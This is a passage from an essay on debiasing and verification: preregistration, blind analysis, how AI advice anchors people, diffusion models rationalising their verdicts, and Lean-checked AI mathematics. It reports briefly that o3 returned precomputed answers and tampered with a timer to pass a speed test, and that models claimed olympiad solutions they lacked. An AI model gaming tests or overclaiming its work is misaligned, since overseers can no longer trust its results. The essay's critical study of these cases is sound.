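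Under the 2008 procedure, analysts may revise their first reading freely if they record the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argue that a record makes bias visible but doesn't prevent it. They suggest limiting the number of changes, or allowing examiners to add features but not remove them. They also suggest having examiners rate their confidence in each feature at the start, and requiring a second examiner who doesn't know the background before a confident reading can be changed. Each rule would catch different mistakes. A ban on removals might have preserved Green's correct first readings, but it would have let him add the five points that did not exist.

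These methods protect the first record, but a person can still ignore it when making the final decision. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) describe their experiment with 308 laypeople who judged how likely an offender was to reoffend. Irrelevant case details biased the judgements just as much when participants read them after completing a standard scoring tool as when they read them before. Critics replied that the method requires people never to see irrelevant details, and that the participants had been told the correct score, which real assessors are not. Both points limit how far the result applies to trained professionals, but it is still a good reason not to expect much from the order of information alone if people can use everything that arrives later in their final judgement.

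The FBI changed its procedures after the Mayfield case. According to the 2011 *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*, examiners had to document their analysis of a print separately from the comparison. In certain cases, including some that rest on a single print, the second examiner also did not know the first one's conclusion. A review of earlier cases like Mayfield's found no other false matches, according to a presentation published by NIST, the US standards agency. However, Ulery and colleagues found that examiners rated inconclusive comparisons and exclusions as substantially harder when they had to document their work by marking features.

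### Committing to a plan before the data

Researchers who preregister a study do for the whole study what Green should have done for one print. Suppose a psychologist thinks a short nap improves memory. Before she recruits anyone, she writes down how many people she will test, how she will measure memory, whom she will exclude and which statistical comparison she will make. She posts the plan on a public registry that dates it and prevents later edits. Once she has the data, she runs the planned comparison and reports the result. She can also run other analyses if she labels them as unplanned.

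Without a plan, a researcher studying naps might try ten reasonable analyses and report only one that gave a significant result. If naps did nothing and the analyses were independent, she would have about a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95^10). A plan lets readers see that she committed to one analysis in advance, which can make her result more convincing, just as an honest prediction can be more convincing than a theory fitted afterwards.

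A preregistered study can still disappear into a drawer if the result is dull. Registered reports, which the psychologist Chris Chambers helped to introduce at the journal *Cortex* in 2013, deal with this by moving the journal's decision forward:

1. The researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data.
2. Reviewers criticise the design while the researchers can still change it.
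3. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the study however it turns out.
4. The researchers carry out the plan, and reviewers check that they followed it and that their conclusions fit the data.

Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Researchers found support for their first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The 96% figure is implausibly high. Even if every ordinary study had been certain to detect a real effect, and had only a 5% chance of finding one where none existed, about 96% of the hypotheses would have had to be true.

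It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to registration. Researchers chose the format themselves and may have preferred it when they were unsure of the answer. Of the 71 registered reports, 41 were replications, which people often carry out because they doubt the original study. Replication can't be the whole explanation, since only half of the other 30 reports supported their hypothesis. The format also combines a fixed plan, early criticism and a promise to publish, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Many negative results may be missing from the ordinary literature because nobody published the studies, rather than because researchers adjusted their analyses.

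Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) made a similar comparison over time in medicine, using large trials of heart disease treatments funded by one US institute. In 2000, researchers began having to register their main outcome in advance. Before then, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Existing treatments may also have become harder to improve on over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole fall.

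A plan restrains researchers only if somebody compares it with the finished paper. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) did so for 27 early preregistered studies in *Psychological Science*. They found that researchers had departed from their plans in 25 of the studies, and had disclosed every departure in only one of those 25. Changing a plan can be sensible, for instance when a measuring device breaks, but readers need to know about the change.

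One embarrassing example comes from research on preregistration itself. In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues, including leading advocates of preregistration, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and reproduced them in 86% of attempts. They credited methods such as large samples and preregistration, and stated that all the analyses were preregistered. The individual experiments had preregistered plans, but the analysis behind the main claim did not. The project was designed largely to test whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment.

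Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer pointed out the discrepancy, and the journal retracted the paper in September 2024. In its notice, the journal also raised the concern that the researchers had chosen outcomes and analyses after seeing the data. The researchers accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the other criticisms. The retraction removes one piece of evidence that these methods make findings reliable, but it doesn't show that they fail. Critics were able to find the problem partly because they could compare the paper with dated plans. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so even without the retraction it could not have shown which method was responsible for its results.

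Aba Szollosi and colleagues (2020) make a deeper objection, that preregistration cannot repair a weak theory. An astrologer could preregister the prediction that people born in April are bolder than average, follow the plan and get a significant result by luck. The plan would protect the statistics but give no reason to expect the result. If a theory implies a particular outcome, they argue, anyone can work that out afterwards, so writing it down beforehand adds nothing.

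They are right that a dated plan is no substitute for a good theory. Their second argument holds only for theories precise enough to leave the researcher no choice. Most psychological theories imply something like "naps help memory" and leave open which kind of memory, how long a nap and whom to exclude. A plan fixes those choices. In a survey by Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues (2022), researchers generally thought that preregistration improved their planning, but many said that it made projects take longer. Registered reports also make researchers wait for a round of review before they can start.

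### Hiding the result from the people who analyse it

Physicists often can't write a complete analysis plan in advance, because they discover faults in their instruments only when they study the data. If they can see the result, they may search hard for faults until it looks right and then stop. To guard against this, they can do a blind analysis, in which they see most of the data but not the answer. For example, they might hide the part of the data where a new particle would appear, or have someone add a secret number to the final measurement. They reveal the answer only after they have corrected for faults, estimated their uncertainty and agreed that the analysis is finished, and they publish it whatever it is.

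When Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass in the early 1930s, his result depended on an angle in the apparatus. He asked the machinist to make it roughly 340 degrees, and did not measure it exactly until he had finished everything else. Until then he could not calculate the ratio, so he could not steer it towards the accepted value.

In a recent experiment at Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, physicists measured how fast muons, heavier relatives of electrons, wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set the experiment's clock slightly off its nominal rate and kept the true rate secret. The team spent years analysing times it could not convert to seconds, and learned the rate in February 2021, after agreeing that the work was complete. The result matched an earlier experiment and disagreed with the standard theoretical prediction. In 2025,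 theorists published a revised prediction that largely removed the disagreement. Keeping the rate secret had protected the measurement from wishful corrections, but had no effect on the prediction it was compared with.

Ana could use a simpler version, in which a colleague runs the old release on one spare machine and the new release on another without telling her which is which. She would have to decide whether each crash looked like the one at two in the morning before she knew which answer suited her. This would take a few minutes of the colleague's time. The burden is greater for a large experiment, because somebody has to guard the secret and the team can't use an absurd result as a clue that something is broken. Physicists who find a real mistake after revealing the answer should correct it, but they must report both results and say when they found the mistake.

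### Arguing for the opposite

A person working alone can at least change the question she asks herself. An Interpol guide for fingerprint examiners recommends asking "what if it was the other way round?" An examiner who dismisses a difference because the area is blurred should ask whether she would also have dismissed a similarity there.

In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston studied much the same question in students with strong views about the death penalty. The students read two studies on whether it deters murder, one supporting each side. Such readers tend to find fault with the study they dislike and report more extreme views afterwards. Telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible made little difference. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced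 the opposite result. People told to be fair may believe they already are, but the question about the opposite result gives them something specific to do.

The evidence for the change in students' views is weaker than the evidence for the change in how they judged the studies. Students estimated their own change in views, and Arthur Miller and colleagues found in 1993 that people report becoming more extreme even when comparisons of their opinions before and after do not confirm it.

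Thomas Mussweiler and colleagues (2000) asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after mentioning either a high price or a low one. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks on average. When the researchers also asked why the price they had mentioned might be wrong, the gap fell to about 350 marks. This brief question reduced the bias by roughly two-thirds but did not eliminate it, even among experts.

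In 1982, Craig Anderson tried two remedies for the stubborn beliefs in the firefighter experiments. Some people considered how both possible patterns might arise before they saw the cases. Others explained the opposite pattern after the experimenters had discredited the first. Both methods reduced the influence of the invented cases. But explaining any outcome tends to make it seem more likely, so someone who explains only the opposite of a true belief could talk herself out of it. The aim should be to put equal effort into both explanations and then look for a test that distinguishes them.

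Which alternative a person considers also matters. In a 2009 study by Barbara O'Brien, people read a mock police file, and those who had to name a suspect early then favoured evidence against him. Asking them why he might be innocent reduced the bias, but asking them to think of additional suspects did not, perhaps because people can list other names and still read the evidence with the first suspect in mind.

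More elaborate methods do not necessarily work better. Intelligence agencies teach a method called analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations and rates how much each piece of evidence conflicts with each explanation. Mandeep Dhami and colleagues tested it on 50 analysts in 2019. They found little sign that it reduced confirmation bias and some sign that it made judgements less consistent. Many of the analysts did not follow all the steps, so the method may have performed poorly partly because it was laborious.

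### Judging before hearing the answer

Meetings often go wrong because one person proposes an answer and everyone else reacts to it. Massey's verification may have gone wrong in the same way. From the 1950s onwards, the psychologist Norman Maier advised leaders to have a group discuss the problem before anyone proposed solutions. In his role-playing exercises, groups that did this more often reached solutions he considered good. The exercises had no single right answer, so the results depend partly on his standards.

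Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2010) used problems whose best answer people could find only by combining facts held by different members of a group. People who learned the others' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts and made worse decisions. Postponing proposals makes a meeting longer, and it can't help someone who has privately made up her mind. It is quicker to have everyone write down an answer before anyone speaks, which at least prevents the first speaker from influencing the others' initial judgements.

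The same problem arises when the first proposal comes from an AI system. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion supposedly made by AI. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they relied on such advice. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people made their own choice first, some had to ask for the advice, and some had to wait for it. Together, these methods made people follow bad advice less often than when they were shown the advice with an explanation, but people still followed some of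 it. Those who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. People tended to like the most effective methods least, so a company that chooses its software by customer satisfaction might remove them.

Making people decide first can also make them resist good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They had apparently become attached to their first answers, much as people do after explaining a belief. The extra step did not take them longer overall, perhaps because they would have examined the X-ray anyway.

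Whether the doctor or the chatbot gives an opinion first may matter less when they have to compare their reasoning. In a 2025 trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians worked through difficult cases. Those who used ordinary reference materials scored 75%. Others worked with a chatbot that listed where its assessment agreed with theirs and where it differed. They scored 85% if the chatbot went first and 82% if they did, a difference that chance could easily explain. The chatbot alone scored 90%, and it was much less capable than the systems of late 2026.

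If a diagnostic system is usually better than a doctor, a rule that makes her resist its answers can lead to deaths, and on average she might do best to copy them. Her own answer is still worth recording first. Suppose she is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, the system is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 70% of the questions, and when they agree they will be right 96% of the time. On the other 30%, the system will be right only three times in four. If the doctor had seen the system's answer first and adopted it, nobody would know which questions these were. The disagreements identify the patients who most need another test, although they don't improve any diagnosis by themselves.

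## Making machines test before they explain

A doctor who records her own diagnosis first has at least formed a judgement before the system can influence it. The counterpart for a language model is an instruction to write its reasons before its answer. This often helps an ordinary model, which writes from left to right and can draw on what it has already written. But probes could often predict a model's answer before it began writing its reasons, so a model may not settle its reasons and answer in the order it writes them. In a newer kind of model, researchers can observe the two orders differing.

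### Forcing the reasons to come first

A masked diffusion model starts with a row of blanks as long as the response. At each step it predicts all the blanks at once, keeps the most confident predictions and leaves the rest blank for the next step. It can therefore settle the last word of a response before the first, and researchers can record the step at which each word became final.

In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) gave one such model, LLaDA-8B, 500 real-world claims with evidence about each, and asked it to say whether each claim was true and write a short justification. It was right 86.2% of the time when the prompt asked for the verdict first and 89.0% when it asked for the justification first. In both cases it fixed the verdict within the first few steps, so the instruction changed the layout of the response but barely changed the order of the decisions.

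Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had filled in a set share of the justification:

| Share written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter was mostly formatting, which probably explains why accuracy held up at the 25% mark. After that, the model often favoured the right verdict at first, then reversed it as the justification grew.

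Two further experiments suggest why. When Devasier gave the model a wrong verdict and let it fill in the reasons, it rationalised the verdict in 56% of cases, usually through bad logic and sometimes by inventing facts. For example, the model was told that it was false that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court on 26 October 2020, which is true. It wrote that the date was really 26 September, although the evidence contained no dates. Devasier then gave the model its own faulty justifications and left the verdict blank. The model chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% when it had justifications written by people.

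The justification influenced the verdict, as a faithful one should. But the procedure didn't check whether the justification was true, so a mistake in it could overturn a correct verdict.

These results come from one small model, run once, with room for only about 48 tokens of justification. On arithmetic, the same model was more accurate when it had to delay its answer. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) gave three diffusion models 640 multiple-choice problems and withheld the answer until about halfway through generation. For comparison, they instead withheld one word of the reasoning that the model would have fixed equally early. LLaDA-8B scored 90.0% with the answer delayed and 87.5% in the comparison. Dream-7B, a weaker model, scored 69.7% and 55.8%.

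The difference between the tasks is a likely explanation. A model can often judge a claim quickly when it has the evidence, and a long justification then mostly adds opportunities for error, but a sum with several steps has to be worked through. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that LLaDA-8B settled its answers to simple additions after about 10 of 256 steps, and its answers to nested formulas after about 203. It still got only one of the nested formulas right.

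A left-to-right model, unlike a diffusion model, has to generate text in the order it appears. When Yu and colleagues told Qwen2.5-7B to put the answer first, it lost up to 67% of its accuracy, while LLaDA, a diffusion model, lost at most 14%. It therefore makes sense for a left-to-right model to give its reasons first when a problem needs working out. But asking a diffusion model to reason first can have the opposite effect. Yeom and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" raised the share of responses in which the answer became final before most of the reasoning from 15.9% to 24.5%.

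### Checks that ignore the prose

Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its answer, both are text generated by the same model. A program can provide a check that does not depend on how convincing that text is.

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that finds the median, the middle value in a sorted list of numbers. A test runs the program on the list 3, 1, 2 and expects the answer 2. If the program returns the middle number without sorting the list first, it will return 1 and fail, however well the model has explained why it works. Verification here means running this kind of test.

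For mathematics, the equivalent is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most widely used in recent AI work is Lean. Here are two statements in it, based on the multiplication that a model might get wrong:

```
example : 17 * 24 = 408 := rfl
example : 17 * 24 = 398 := rfl
```

The proof offered is `rfl`, which means that both sides have the same value when Lean computes them. Lean accepts the first line and rejects the second. The proof of a serious theorem may need thousands or millions of lines, but a small central program checks them all against fixed rules.

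This kind of checking also mostly removes the need to count attempts. A model can fail a thousand times before it finds a proof that Lean accepts, and the failures do not weaken the proof.

The drawback is that Lean requires steps that mathematicians leave out. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a well-known proof that relies on *n*^*k* being smaller than 2^*n*. On paper, a mathematician can ignore the small values of *n* for which this is false (2 to 9 when *k* is 3, for instance), but in Lean the author must deal with them separately. The proof also assumes that a computer can carry out a few simple operations in a reasonable time. This is so obvious that the blog's earlier account of the proof did not mention it, but proving it in Lean is very complicated.

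### From confident proofs to checked ones

In early 2025, models were much better at writing like mathematicians than at proving things. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts mark several leading models' proofs for the six problems of that year's US Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the marks and every other model less than 5%. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problems. Some generalised from a few small cases without proof, a shortcut much like the one Claude 3.7 Sonnet took on the Putnam problem.

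Progress was fast. By July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. But people still had to check the proofs, which became harder as the problems did. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), which presented attempts at ten research problems, warned that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". When an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, the company sent the proof privately to mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

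That approach cannot keep up with hundreds of proofs at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) notes that OpenAI's model had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Lean had checked only some of the proofs, and OpenAI warned that the unchecked ones might contain mistakes. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated one manuscript and two others that depended on it. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long manuscript, and it is the kind of mistake that Lean catches.

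Later that month, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero, so a better method could shrink the exponent only by a constant factor. OpenAI's model found a method whose exponent is roughly *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which falls below any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows. This refutation came with a Lean proof, as did a separate one that an internal Claude model found and Anthropic published. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within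 days.

A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture appeared in November. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of bits with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026), from the start-up Physical Superintelligence, describes a research system running a non-public Anthropic model. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and the proof passed Lean's check.

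In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced an earlier proof of the conjecture, but the 19-page proof contained a fallacy. Before studying it closely, Scott Aaronson, who had proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that it "looks very approachable and clear". In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) again commented on a proof he did not yet understand. This time he believed it was correct because Lean had accepted it and other experts had read and understood it, which are reasons that don't depend on how clear the proof looked to him.

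### Proving the right statement

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top. It does not guarantee that the statement means what its author intended. Lean also accepts this line:

```
example : 3 - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

By default, Lean treats 3 and 5 as natural numbers, which have no negatives, and it stops subtraction on them at zero. The line is correct under that rule, but someone who wanted a theorem about ordinary subtraction and forgot the rule could end up with a valid proof of a different statement.

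Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked OpenAI's formal statement for this kind of problem and found that it correctly stated the intended result. Its bound is slightly weaker than the one in the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the new method differs from trying every combination only for inputs with at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number more than 39,000 digits long. The theorem is true, but it would be a mistake to read it as a fast new algorithm, because it concerns how the number of steps grows as inputs become enormous and doesn't make any problem that fits in a computer quicker to solve.

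Checking that the formal version matches the intended meaning still requires judgement. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that Anthropic used AI models to compare its Lean proof with the printed one. The headline conflates this comparison with the check of the proof, which Lean did. A blind spot that these models shared with the model that wrote the proof could therefore affect only the comparison. The simpler proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali are further reason to trust the result.

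A person can make the comparison without reading the whole proof, which usually saves the most work. For one set of results with Lean proofs, noze counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that the proof took up 17.4 million lines of Lean. Nobody will read them all, but a mathematician can read the statement and the definitions it uses.

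Ordinary software tests are easier to pass without doing the job. The faulty median program would pass if the only test used the list 1, 2, 3, which is already in order. So would a program that always answers 2. Models sometimes exploit such gaps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a calculation, its program skipped the calculation and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed. It also interfered with the timer. Developers can keep some tests hidden or generate fresh ones at random, but the wrong program will still pass a test written by someone who misunderstood the task.

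### Questions without a checker

No program can determine whether a city should close its centre to cars, whether a frail patient should have an operation, or whether a treaty caused a war. Parts of these questions can be checked, as when a historian looks up a quotation or a hospital later compares a diagnosis with a biopsy. But a biopsy doesn't show whether the operation was worth the risk, and nobody can rerun the decade without the treaty to see whether the war would still have happened.

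Developers can use a checker during training to reward right answers automatically, and users can run it afterwards to catch wrong ones. When there is no checker, as with advice on traffic policy, developers often have to rely on what people or other models approve of, and users have little besides the explanation to judge by.

A model can also make an open question look like a checkable one. If asked about closing the city centre to cars, it might write a traffic simulation, run it and report that journeys would take 12% longer. The code could pass every test and still depend on a guess about how many drivers would switch to the bus. A user would learn more by changing that guess and rerunning the simulation than by inspecting the code. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI went wrong similarly: its numbers were accurate, but a limit it had chosen was faulty.

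### When output outruns checking

Producing ideas faster does not speed up checking that needs a laboratory, a patient or an expert's time. Suppose researchers in a laboratory think of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight. If AI increases the number of hypotheses by 50% and the number of tests by 10%, they will have fifteen hypotheses a month and test about nine. The share they test falls from 80% to 59%, and the backlog grows about three times as fast.

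A laboratory with forty hypotheses may choose better ones to test than a laboratory with ten. But if a model writes an equally persuasive case for each hypothesis, the laboratory may test the ones that are best written. It may also start to treat some of the untested ones as established because nobody has refuted them.

Academic conferences have a similar problem, because every paper needs expert readers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, from the committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science, reports how fast submissions have risen at other conferences. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, received 12,000 papers for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Two other theory conferences, SODA and ITCS, received 50% and 66% more papers, respectively, for 2027 than for 2026. AI is unlikely to be the only cause, since ICLR was already growing quickly, and a count of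 papers does not show how carefully reviewers read them. But conferences must decide on every paper by a fixed date, so each paper will get less attention unless the number of reviewers grows as fast.

Software is a more favourable case, since automated tests can run on every change with little effort. Suppose a company's developers use AI to make twice as many code changes, and the share the company later reverses does not rise. If the developers were approving changes they no longer had time to check, that share should eventually rise as the bad changes came to light.

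Such a result would count against the idea that faster output always means worse output. It would be weaker evidence that the code was equally good, because a company reverses a change only when somebody notices a serious fault and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. Also, if the number of changes doubles and the share reversed stays the same, the number of reversals doubles too.

### Asking authors to explain

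People can know from a machine-checked proof that a theorem is true without having any idea why. When OpenAI released its manuscripts in October, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), appeared on a website that labels papers by how well people understand them, with the label "some parts".

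Checking a proof yourself doesn't necessarily help. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his supervisor asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. This is the reverse of the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel they understand something but cannot fill in the steps.

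Conferences need people who can explain results as well as results that are correct. STOC itself received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. For 2027, its committee feared a flood of papers by authors who had used AI to solve problems they did not understand, and who could not answer basic questions about their own work. STOC describes its response as a set of experiments:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
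- Authors give their names, and the papers are public.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains it.
- Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but must disclose how.

The video lasts 20 to 30 minutes and covers the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, AI may help with the slides, but an author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

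Despite the rules, the STOC list shows 1,665 submissions. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or more without limits. A cap of five does little if many more people submit one or two papers each, though the total might have been higher without the cap and the work of making a video.

The video also tests the author rather than the proof, which can be correct even if the talk is poor. It can fail as a test of understanding too, because a model can write a fluent script and the author can rehearse it until it sounds like her own. She can't prepare as easily for a question she hasn't seen, such as what would go wrong if one assumption were dropped. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theorists has proposed hiring guidelines that come closer to testing candidates with such questions. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from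 July 2026 onwards, along with any earlier ones, and examine more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for instance through a blackboard talk. Interviewers can interrupt such a talk with questions the candidate has not rehearsed.
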